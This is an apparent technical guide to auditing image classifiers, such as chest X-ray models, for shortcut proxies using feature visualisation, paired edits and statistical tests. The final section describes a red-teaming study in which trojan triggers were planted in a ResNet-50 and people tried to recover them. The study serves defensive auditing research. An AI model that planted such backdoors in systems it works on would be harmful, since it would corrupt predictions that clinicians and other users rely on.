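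Theorem 2 concerns the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, the class again contains an f′ that has the same extremes as f and for which the decoder gives the wrong answer. The half-visible drain is an example, since 0 and 1 are on opposite sides of the midpoint. The proof shows only that the decoder is wrong at some input, not that it is wrong at most inputs.

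The table lists what the extremes can guarantee under different assumptions about f.

| What the user knows about f | Meaning | Can the user predict f(x), even approximately? | Can the user tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any function is possible | No | No |
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps | No | No |
| Network with the lowest expected loss | The best possible predictor for some distribution of data | No | No |
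| Lipschitz, with known constant L | Its steepness never exceeds L | No | Only if L is small |
| Piecewise affine | Linear on each of several regions | No | No |
| Monotonic | It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| Convex | It never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| Affine, one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes |
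| Constant | The same score for every input | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions are of little use in an audit. A constant function has only one score, and two points determine a straight line. For the Lipschitz case, suppose a function of one input scores 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If L = 1, the function must be a straight line. If L = 1.5, every input below 1/3 must score closer to the minimum and every input above 2/3 closer to the maximum, but those in between could do either. If L is 2 or more, the impossibility proof applies. Image classifiers are usually much steeper than this, because changes too faint to notice can change the predicted class. Convexity helps slightly by lowering the proven error from half the range to a quarter.

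Models A and B are affine functions with several inputs, but the published proof for that class does not account for them. According to the proof, a function with its minimum at (0, 0) is fully recoverable, but if its maximum is at (1, 1), the extremes determine only the sum of the two weights. The "No" in the table is still correct because the proof includes other counterexamples, in which one input raises the score and the other lowers it.

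### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

Tagade and Rumbelow reply that other evaluation methods have no such guarantee either, since two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future image. They therefore regard feature visualisation as a useful complement to accuracy figures, not a "magic bullet".

This reply is fair about worst cases, as the matched archive shows. But a test set does offer a weaker, statistical guarantee. If a classifier is correct on 190 of 200 randomly chosen X-rays, its accuracy on other X-rays from the same population is probably within about three percentage points of 95%. An optimised image can't support such an estimate because it isn't drawn at random from any population.

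The theorems also don't establish how often trained networks resemble the counterexamples. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily produce, but they leave how likely this is as an open problem. The result in the third row of the table doesn't settle it, because its proof allows the data distribution to be chosen freely. The chosen distribution has inputs spread evenly over all possible values and random labels whose probabilities match the counterexample, which is nothing like a collection of X-rays.

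Experiments with people have had mixed results. Geirhos and colleagues discuss work by Borowski and colleagues in which participants who had seen a unit's optimised images could tell better than chance which of two photographs activated it strongly. The choice was fairly easy, because one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of an intervention, such as covering part of an image, and found no evidence that optimised images helped more than simpler alternatives.

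Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's implication that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. They used 84 Inception-V1 units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people understood the optimised images. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole optimisation path departed from a straight line, did not correlate with people's performance (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

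But the worst case is quite ordinary when a proxy accompanies the disease in almost every training image. The counterexamples are pairs of functions, such as Models A and B, that agree at the extremes and disagree in between. These two models fit the matched archive equally well, so the data don't steer training towards Model B. An auditor therefore can't assume that a trained network weights the features sensibly.

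Strong responses also account for little of what an internal channel does on real images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on ImageNet photographs. On average, the 0.2% of photographs that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for only 31%. In one channel, the highest activations came from scenes of snow and skiing and the lower ones from dog-like animals, so an image optimised for that channel would probably show only the snow. Class logits may behave differently from internal channels.

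### One facet at a time

A *facet* is one of several visually different kinds of input that activate the same unit or class. Rows of vegetables and the front of a shop, for example, are facets of ImageNet's "grocery store" class. A medical classifier can have facets as well, and some of them may be proxies. Let t be the visibility of a hospital's metal token, and suppose the pneumothorax margin is

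m = max(6d, 5t)

The best image has a fully visible drain and a margin of 6. Adding a token would leave the margin at 6, so even a small penalty keeps the token out. But an X-ray with a token and no drain has a margin of 5. An auditor who made only one image would find the drain and miss a proxy that is almost as strong. If the margin were 6d + 5t instead, both features would raise it, and both could appear in the image.

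Achara and colleagues found several distinct patterns of shortcut use within single medical datasets, so this is a realistic concern.

### Starting the search in different places

The simplest remedy is to repeat the search from several random starting images (seeds). In the example above, the gradient depends only on the larger of the two terms. A search that starts at d = 0.1 and t = 0.2 has terms of 0.6 and 1.0, so it strengthens the token and never produces the drain.

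Different random starts often produce the same image. Erhan and colleagues found early on that this usually happened, according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a model of a cell in the visual cortex. The cell responds to stripes of a certain orientation at more than 80% of its maximum, wherever the dark and light bands fall. Yet four of six runs from random noise converged to the single best arrangement of the bands, which hid the cell's strong response to other arrangements.

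Nguyen and colleagues therefore started from real images of different kinds. For each class, their procedure was:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record the activations in a late layer, which has 4,096 units.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers and then to two, so that similar images lie close together on a plane.
3. Divide the images on the plane into 10 clusters.
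4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Start gradient ascent from each of the 10 averages.

For the "grocery store" class, the results included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of a shop. For "bell pepper", they included single red peppers, groups of peppers and green peppers on the plant.

Starting the search from a particular kind of image doesn't guarantee that it will produce that kind. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the search produced what looked like a whole pepper. They suggest that whole peppers are more common and attract the search from further away, or that the network never learned to associate stuffing with the class. The first explanation would mean that the search missed a facet the network had learned, and the second that the network had no such facet. For one internal unit, searches that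 started from a white photocopier and a truck both produced something like a yellow dog.

The method also has drawbacks specific to audits. It needs training images, which the auditor may not have. In the matched archive, every cluster of pneumothorax images contains drains, so every search starts from an average that contains traces of them. If the classifier ignores drains, the gradient may do little to erase these traces, so a drain counts as evidence only if the search made it clearer. The method may also miss rare proxies. A token in 2% of 1,300 images would appear in only 26, probably too few to form one of 10 clusters when the images otherwise look alike. Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand and say that finding the true number of facets is an open question.

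### Rewarding differences between images

*Feature Visualization* describes a method that needs no real images. It optimises several images together and adds a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them. For each image, the method first computes a table of numbers called a Gram matrix from the activations in one layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ,ᵧ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

Here i and j are channels, and the sum runs over all positions x, y in the layer. The entry Gᵢⱼ is large if the two channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images a and b:

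C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

where vec writes a matrix out as a single list. The search maximises the activations and μC together, and μ sets the weight of the diversity term.

Suppose a layer has one channel for drain tubing and another for tokens. An image with only tubing has the Gram entries (4, 0, 0, 0), and an image with only a token has (0, 0, 0, 4). Two tubing images have a cosine similarity of 1, while a tubing image and a token image have a similarity of 0. Replacing one of two tubing images with a token image therefore raises C from −2 to 0, since the formula counts each pair twice. If the margin is max(6d, 5t), the replacement also lowers the total margin from 12 to 11, so it is worthwhile when 2μ exceeds 1.

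In *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved the other way, but all of them showed fur. Real photographs confirmed this reading. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

The diversity term can also introduce misleading features. Optimisation can add a meaningless detail that lowers the margin by 0.1 if the detail makes the images different enough. *Feature Visualization* gives stray eyes as an example. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responded to balls, they mixed different types instead of separating footballs from golf or tennis balls. In an audit, a token that appears only with a high μ is therefore weaker evidence than one that appears without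 the term.

The Gram matrix adds up activations over the whole layer, so moving a token from one corner to another barely changes it. The diversity term therefore does little to make the search try both corners, even if the classifier responds differently to them.

Adding up the similarities can also leave facets out. Cadena and colleagues make this point about average distances between images, and it applies to the cosine term too. Suppose facets 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0, and facet 3 has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them. Counting each pair once, a batch with one image of each facet has a total similarity of 1.42. A batch with two copies of facet 1 and one of facet 2 has a total of 1, so minimising the total favours the batch that omits facet 3.

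To avoid duplicate images, Cadena and colleagues reward increasing the smallest distance between any two images in a batch, which is zero if two are identical. They applied this to 256 units in an early layer of VGG-19, an older ImageNet network, and kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. The smallest distance was 2 to 100 times larger, depending on the unit, than in runs from random starts without the reward. Accepting slightly lower activation can therefore reveal much more variety, at least in early layers.

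### Features that lower the score

A classifier can also rely on the absence of something, and an image that maximises the score won't show a feature that lowers it. In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues call this an encoded absence. They took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classification step, and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG-19, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68. When they used patches selected for activating the channel least, the average fell to 0.94. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

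Hesse and colleagues also trained a skin classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch and no malignant lesion did. They first applied a common correction, which penalises the benign output for relying on the patch. On new images without patches, average accuracy was 77%, close to the 81% of a model trained on unbiased data. But when they added patches to the malignant lesions, the corrected model classified only 17% of them as malignant, compared with 88% without patches. The patch still lowered the malignant score, so an image optimised for the malignant logit would contain no patch and would not reveal the problem.

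The remedy is a second search that minimises the output, as already recommended for the margin. For an internal unit, the target must be its value before the step that sets negative numbers to zero, because that step erases the difference between a feature that suppresses the unit and one that has no effect. Like the first search, the second tends to show one facet per run, and it can't distinguish Model A from Model B.

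### What it means when no proxy appears

Suppose an auditor makes several images and none of them contains a drain. If a drain would appear in each run independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 10% chance of showing the drain, ten runs will all miss it about 35% of the time. Reducing that to about 5% takes 29 runs, and rarer features take many more.

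| Chance of appearing in one run | Missed by 10 runs | Missed by 29 runs | Runs needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost never | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 5% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 75% | 299 |

The auditor doesn't know p, and the runs are unlikely to be independent. They share the network, prior, augmentations and number of steps, and random starts often converge to the same image. In the earlier example of a metal token in the corner, the best image under random shifts of up to 16 pixels doesn't contain the token. If every run uses those shifts and reaches that image, p is zero and all 299 seeds would miss the token. Varying the priors and augmentations is therefore more useful than adding seeds.

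Another reason to report every run is that more runs create more false leads. If each image has a 5% chance of containing a meaningless shape that resembles tubing, a set of 29 independent images has a 77% chance of containing at least one.

The value of p depends on how easily the search reaches the feature, so even if p were known, it would not measure how much the classifier relies on the drain. Reliance depends on how the output changes when the feature is present in a patient's X-ray. For example, if the margin is max(6d, 5t), the token might appear in very few runs and still add 5 to the margin of every X-ray that has a token but no drain or other feature the classifier uses.

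Viewers can also see a proxy in the image without recognising it as one. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training images of cows all included grass. If the optimised image showed a realistic cow on grass, it would pass the path similarity check, and a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a collapsed lung with a drain may think the image shows an ordinary treated patient.

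How much a negative result should reassure the auditor depends on how often the procedure detects proxies that are really there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model relies on drains, and that the procedure reveals a drain in 60% of models that rely on them and in 5% of models that do not. If no drain appears, the probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

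If the procedure reveals the drain in 20% of the models that rely on it, the probability falls only to about 0.27, and the auditor has learned very little from the search. These detection rates are invented. Real rates would have to come from models with planted faults, where the experimenter knows which proxy the model uses.

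## Turning an image into a tested claim

Before an optimised image that seems to contain a tube can count as a finding about the classifier, someone has to describe the image, decide whether the tube belongs there, and predict what the classifier will do on real X-rays if it relies on tubes. People who already suspect a particular proxy can bias each step.

### Describing the images without knowing the class

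An auditor who knows that an image represents "pneumothorax", and that drains are a common proxy, can easily see a drain in any pale line. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners look for faults in an image classifier using explanations. Some misread the explanations and identified the wrong fault because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The explanations were heat maps and text. Optimised images are often harder to make out, so the risk with them is probably at least as great.

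Blind reading reduces this risk. At least three readers work separately, without knowing the class or the suspected proxy, and write down the shapes, textures and positions they see. For example, they write "a pale curved line from the lower left edge to the middle" rather than "a chest drain", which is already an interpretation.

The auditor should mix decoys, such as images optimised for an unrelated disease, in with the images shown to readers. If readers report a tube in 12 of 20 pneumothorax images and 2 of 20 decoys, the tube is a reasonable lead. If they report a tube in 9 of the 20 decoys, they are probably seeing tubes in noise. Agreement between readers is weaker evidence than this comparison, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

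A domain expert then learns which class the image represents and separates expected from unexpected content. For a pneumothorax, the expected content is the thin edge of the lung and a dark area beyond it. Letters and metal tokens are unexpected. The expert should ask whether a feature is part of the disease, not whether it is common in X-rays of people who have it. Otherwise, drains could be classed as expected. Ambiguous features, such as a flat fluid surface that may indicate either illness or posture, should go on the list for testing.

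### From a suspicion to a prediction

"The classifier uses drains" is too vague to test. A written prediction could read:

> In adult chest X-rays with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, adding a drain will raise the share classified as pneumothorax by at least 5 percentage points more than a control edit will.

This claim specifies the population, the change, the measure, the direction and the smallest effect that counts. The auditor should also fix the number of images and the classifier's decision threshold before running the test. The claim needs a minimum effect because a large enough sample can detect a difference of 0.1 points, which may not matter. The minimum should depend on how the classifier will be used. An auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can nearly always justify the conclusion they prefer.

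In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) split the evidence for a diagnosis into a few scales. They flagged five scales that seemed to track how the image or diagnosis was obtained, but treated the flags only as suspicions to be tested. For each suspected variable, they calculated the AUC in cases where the variable pointed towards the correct answer and again in cases where it pointed away. Before seeing any results, they decided that a gap of 0.05 between the two AUCs would count as reliance.

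| Suspected variable | Gap in AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| View position (chest X-rays) | 0.225 | 0.210 to 0.242 |
| Film rotation (chest X-rays) | 0.046 | 0.030 to 0.062 |
| Excised or followed-up lesion (skin) | 0.020 | 0.003 to 0.037 |
| Crowding of cells (bone marrow) | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.010 |

View position records whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Front-to-back films are often taken at the bedside of sicker patients. Huang and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied on view position but not on the other three variables. However, the interval for film rotation extends above the threshold of 0.05, so their conclusion about that variable is less certain than it sounds. A stricter rule would accept a claim if the whole interval lies above the threshold, reject it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise call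 the result undecided. Film rotation would then be undecided on this test, although the team also examined it with a separate causal test.

Testing more predictions creates more false leads, just as making more images does. If ten suspicions are all false and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Testing each at 0.5% instead keeps that chance below 5%.

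### The academic-gown test

Tagade and Rumbelow's ResNet-18 prototype for ImageNet's "academic gown" class prominently showed a light-skinned face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns more accurately on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people. To test this, they collected 50 photographs of each group from the internet, trying to match image quality, setting and size.

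The network's accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. The average probability it assigned to "academic gown" was 0.62 for lighter-skinned people and 0.54 for darker-skinned people. Tagade and Rumbelow also inspected the ImageNet training images and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented.

Their prediction had a direction but no minimum effect, and they published no margin of error. For two separate groups of n images, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

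(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

With 50 images per group, this gives 12.5 ± 18.4 percentage points, or roughly −6 to +31. The result is compatible with a large disadvantage for darker-skinned people, with no difference, and with a small difference the other way.

The sample was too small for an effect of this size. If the true difference were 12.5 points, a test with 50 images per group would produce an interval that excludes zero only about 27% of the time. The usual target is 80%, called 80% power, which requires

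n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 220

images in each group.

The figures also don't fit groups of 50, because 72.5% of 50 is 36.25, which is not a whole number of photographs. Groups of 40 would fit both percentages (29 and 24 correct), but the paper does not mention leaving any photographs out. With 40 per group, the interval would widen to about −8 to +33.

A larger sample would show whether the gap exists but not what causes it, because the photographs in the two groups may also differ in lighting or in the colour and cut of the gowns. One check is to repeat the comparison for a garment whose prototype shows no face. If the gap were just as large for that garment, the face in the gown prototype would not explain it.

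### The mortarboard test

Tagade and Rumbelow made a second prediction in the same paper. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat cap that graduates wear, showed a much weaker face than the gown prototype, so they expected the network to mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was also in the picture. They made sure that the photographs with faces contained no gowns.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "mortarboard" | Average probability of "academic gown" |
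|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The paper doesn't report group sizes for this test, but if each group had about 50 photographs, the interval for the difference in accuracy would be roughly 7 to 36 points, which excludes zero. The evidence is also more specific than in the gown test, because the prediction specified the wrong answer as well as the drop in accuracy, and the probability of that answer rose fivefold. The paper doesn't report how many of the errors were actually gowns.

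Photographs of someone wearing a mortarboard also show hair and shoulders, and the cap usually takes up less of the frame than in photographs without a person. Researchers could separate the face's effect from these differences by covering the face in the same photographs, provided that they also covered an equal area of background for comparison.

### The same X-ray with and without the drain

In a paired test, the auditor compares two versions of the same image that differ only in the suspected proxy. The patient and scanner are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a change in the output. But the edit could also change the output if it leaves a blurred border or an unnatural texture, so the auditor needs a control edit that covers the same area and changes the pixels by a similar amount without drawing the proxy. DeGrave and colleagues used such a control when they compared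 swapped laterality markers with swapped random patches.

Suppose an auditor takes one X-ray from each of 200 patients who have neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and makes two edited versions of each X-ray, one with a drain and one with a pale smudge of the same size and brightness. The classifier labels 12 of the originals, 16 of the smudged versions and 46 of the versions with drains as pneumothorax. The table shows how many X-rays changed label between versions. The counts here and in the table are invented.

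| Comparison | Changed to pneumothorax | Changed to no pneumothorax | Net change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original → smudge | 9 | 5 | +2 points | −2 to +6 |
| Original → drain | 38 | 4 | +17 points | +11 to +23 |
| Smudge → drain | 35 | 5 | +15 points | +9 to +21 |

Let b be the number of X-rays that change to pneumothorax, c the number that change the other way, and n the total. The net change and its standard error are

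D = (b − c)/n and SE = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

and the interval is D ± 1.96 SE. In the last row, D is 30/200 = 0.15 and SE is about 0.03. The last row is the one that tests the written prediction, since it compares the drain with the control edit. Its whole interval lies above 5 points, so the prediction succeeds.

Pairing can also reduce the number of images needed. If 15% of images change one way and 2.5% the other, the difference is 12.5 points, as in the gown test. A paired test then needs about 86 images, each in two versions, to detect that difference with 80% power. Two separate groups would need about 440 images in total. The saving disappears if the two versions of an image give almost unrelated results, but that is unlikely when they differ only by a small edit.

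The auditor should record the margin as well as the label. If a drain raises the margin from −4 to −1, the probability of pneumothorax rises from 0.02 to 0.27, but the label stays the same.

Adding drains to healthy X-rays shows how often drains cause false alarms, while the reverse edit, erasing them from X-rays of treated patients, suggests how often the classifier would miss the same disease without treatment. The results can differ because a classifier may detect a large collapse without the drain. In the earlier example with a margin of max(6d, 5t), erasing a drain from an X-ray that also contains a metal token lowers the margin only from 6 to 5.

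Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, showed that a paired test can reveal a classifier's reliance on a proxy feature when accuracy does not. They trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, on data with ten strengths of association between view position and disease. They used a generative editing tool to change the apparent view of each test image. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% at the weakest association to 47% at the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

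As a control, Xing and colleagues flipped the images, shifted them slightly and altered their colours, and the rate of changed predictions stayed flat across the ten settings. The generator did not edit these control images, so the test cannot rule out an effect from the generator's artefacts. But the same generator edited images for all ten settings, so its artefacts alone are unlikely to explain why the rate for those edited images rose steadily with the strength of the association.

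Huang and colleagues used another kind of control, a model that had never learned the proxy. They drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions in a training set. When they moved the dots to the other lesions at test time, the accuracy of the model trained on this set fell by 25.1 points. A model trained without dots scored about the same with the dots in either arrangement (84.6% and 84.9%), so the drop was not just a result of the dots hiding the lesions.

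### X-rays in which the drain and the diagnosis disagree

Real X-rays avoid editing artefacts, but the two informative combinations, a drain without a pneumothorax and a pneumothorax without a drain, can be very scarce. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 1% of images in the public dataset CANDID-PTX have a drain and no pneumothorax, and its test set contained 16 such images. If a classifier were correct on 8 of 16, the 95% interval for its accuracy would be roughly 25% to 75%.

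*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) had only four positive cases in one group of X-rays with drains and describes that group's result as very uncertain. Even if the model had classified all four correctly, its true accuracy could still be 40%. The X-rays with drains in that dataset also had an "R" marker in the corner, so either feature could have caused a difference between the groups.

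Pérez-García and colleagues responded to the shortage by editing the pneumothorax out of more than 600 X-rays and leaving the drain in place. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was 93.3% accurate on the ordinary test set but 17.9% accurate on the edited images, so it still reported a pneumothorax in about 82% of them. A second classifier, which had also learned to outline drains and collapsed lungs, was 93.7% accurate on the ordinary set and 81.7% accurate on the edited images. Poor editing therefore cannot explain most of the first classifier's failure. It could explain some of the second classifier's smaller drop, although the researchers attributed that to a mild dependence on drains.

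Finding the disagreeing cases requires drain labels, which many datasets lack. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) notes that NEATX, a set of drain annotations for public X-rays, covers only images with a pneumothorax, and it trained a network to label drains in the remaining images. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) similarly used a detector, which found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%.

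Even a detector this good can fail when drains are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax contain a drain, and the detector finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 3% of the others, or about 30. Three quarters of the "drain, no pneumothorax" group would then have no drain. Among X-rays without a pneumothorax, the drain classifier from the first table in this reference is right on 2% of those with a drain and 98% of those without one, so it would appear to be 74% accurate on the flagged group. A person should therefore check every X-ray the detector flags, which here means only about 40 images.

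*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) limited such errors by keeping only the X-rays with the most confident drain predictions. It then used them to build test sets of 100 images, divided equally among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. With 25 images per group, the margin of error is up to about 20 percentage points. Selecting confident predictions also favours conspicuous drains, which may make a classifier's dependence on drains look stronger than it is in ordinary X-rays.

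### Response, reliance and harm

A successful test can support three different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

*Response* means the feature changes the classifier's output in at least some images. An optimised image with a recognisable drain suggests a response, and a paired edit that raises the margin confirms one.

*Reliance* means the feature affects decisions in the cases the classifier ordinarily handles. It depends on how common the feature is and whether other evidence would lead to the same decision. In the invented example, adding a drain raised the false alarm rate by 17 points. If 1% of healthy X-rays contain a drain, this adds 17 false alarms per 10,000 healthy X-rays. The reliance could be much more serious among patients with a pneumothorax if the classifier detects the disease only when a drain is present.

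*Harm* means that the reliance makes someone worse off, which depends on what people do with the output. Suppose 300 patients a year have an untreated pneumothorax, and reliance on drains lowers the detection rate among them from 90% to 70%. The classifier misses 60 more patients. Few of them may come to harm if a radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour anyway, but many could if the hospital uses the classifier to decide which X-rays can wait until morning. If the hospital instead uses the classifier to check whether a treated lung has recovered, a drain could keep triggering false alarms, and patients could keep their drains too long.

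Tagade and Rumbelow move between these conclusions rather quickly. The gown prototype suggests that a light-skinned face raises the score. The test on photographs compares accuracy between two groups of people, which could differ even if the network ignored faces. Tagade and Rumbelow then warn that such an imbalance could have real-world consequences for some demographic groups. That is a reasonable concern about image classifiers in general, but a test of academic gowns provides no evidence of harm. Huang and colleagues go further with their view-position result, which shows a large loss of performance on real patients whose view position points to the wrong answer, though they do not measure what happened to those patients.

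### When the prediction fails

A failed prediction belongs in the audit record, along with the optimised image, the readers' descriptions, the prediction's original wording, the number of X-rays, and the result with its interval. The record should also include the most likely reason for the failure, because the next step depends on it.

| Result | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The interval extends both above and below the threshold | Too few X-rays | Repeat the same prediction with a larger new sample |
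| Radiologists do not recognise the added drain as a drain | The edit failed | Improve the edits without looking at the classifier's output, then repeat the test |
| The drain has an effect only in X-rays with no other sign of disease | The classifier uses the drain when other evidence is missing | Write a narrower prediction and test it on new X-rays |
| The whole interval lies below the threshold | The readers misread the image, the image prior added the drain, or the response is too weak to matter | Record the suspicion as cleared for this model and population |

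Testing a narrower prediction requires the new X-rays, because an auditor who divides the original sample by age, sex, hospital and scanner will probably find, by chance alone, some group in which drains seem to matter.

A test result that clears a suspicion also has limits. A test with large drains in adults does not cover thin drains in newborns, and retraining can change which features a classifier uses. The record should therefore specify the model version and the kind of drain.

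Recording the suspicions that fail also lets the auditor calculate how often a suspicion from an optimised image turns out to be correct. Tagade and Rumbelow report two predictions, and both results went in the expected direction, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. An auditor who has tested 12 such suspicions and confirmed 3 has a rough basis for deciding how seriously to take the next one.

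## How often people find known faults from these images

An audit record shows how many leads from optimised images turned out to be correct, but not how many proxies the images failed to reveal, because nobody knows how many there were. Counting the missed proxies requires a model with planted faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and asked 1,000 people to identify them from images produced by nine methods.

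### Twelve planted faults

Each planted fault, or trojan, pairs a trigger with the wrong class it makes the network predict. Four triggers are patches, small pictures such as a smiley face or a strawberry that the researchers pasted into a photograph. Four are styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain, which change the texture of the whole photograph. The other four are natural objects that already appear in the photograph: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. The fork, for example, tends to make the network predict "cicada".

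The researchers planted the faults by training the network further on images with some altered labels. In validation photographs, the patches produced the intended wrong class 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the natural objects only 31% to 43%. Two of the patches and two of the styles work only in photographs of one class. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but has no planted effect in photographs of other classes.

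For each fault, each method made 100 images, and the researchers kept the 10 that best met the method's objective. Participants chose which of eight options these 10 images most resembled. For the fork, the options were a car, a fork, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a tap and a stapler. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

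### Success rates by method

Four of the nine methods are forms of feature visualisation. They target either the logit of the wrong class or a set of internal units that strongly raise that logit, and they parameterise the image with either Fourier coefficients or a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. With a CPPN, the search adjusts the network's weights. Another method, TABOR, reconstructs a trigger while penalising its size.

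Three methods optimise a patch to be pasted into photographs. The adversarial patch method adjusts the patch's pixels directly. The two "robust feature-level" methods draw the patch with BigGAN, a generator of realistic photographs. One alters the generator's internal activations, and the other retrains it. The ninth method, SNAFUE, searches 265,457 real images for the ones whose activations most resemble those of optimised patches. Casper and colleagues devised SNAFUE and the retrained-generator method, and took the other seven from earlier work.

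The table shows the share of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over the four faults of each kind. The last column gives the number of faults that more than half of the people identified.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All faults | Faults identified by a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, class logit | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% | 0 of 12 |
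| Feature visualisation, Fourier, internal units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% | 0 of 12 |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, class logit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% | 5 of 12 |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, internal units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% | 1 of 12 |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% | 0 of 12 |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 3 of 12 |
| Generator patch, altered activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% | 6 of 12 |
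| Generator patch, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% | 4 of 12 |
| All nine sets of images together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% | 6 of 12 |

People who saw the standard Fourier images of the class logit did no better than chance overall, and only 2% of them recognised the elephant-skin fault. If 100 people guessed independently, a result that low would occur about once in 5,000 surveys, so the images probably steered people towards wrong options. In an audit, images like these could produce a false lead.

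Multiple choice can also make a method look successful when it has failed. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise, yet 45% of people correctly chose jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect the noise may have looked more like some of the correct styles than like the other options.

Identification rates vary widely between faults. With a CPPN and the class logit as the target, 97% of people identified the smiley face and 1% identified the strawberry. Because of this variation and because there are only 12 faults, the averages are imprecise estimates of how a method would perform on other faults. If the 12 faults are treated as a random sample, the 47% average for the best single method has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 71%.

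For every patch and every natural object, a majority of people found the trigger using images from at least one method. This is a reason to use several methods, but among people who saw all nine sets of images together, a majority found the trigger for only six faults. The uninformative images may have distracted them from the informative ones. An auditor would have the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell which set of images to trust without knowing the trigger.

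No method helped most people find any of the styles. This is worrying for medical audits because a scanner's grain or a hospital's image processing affects the whole X-ray, much as a style affects a whole photograph. These results suggest that people would be unlikely to recognise such a cue in an optimised image if a classifier used it.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human readers with CLIP. Its average confidence in the correct option was no higher than 21% with any method, while people using the best method chose correctly 47% of the time. CLIP dates from 2021, so this result is a poor guide to what newer models could do.

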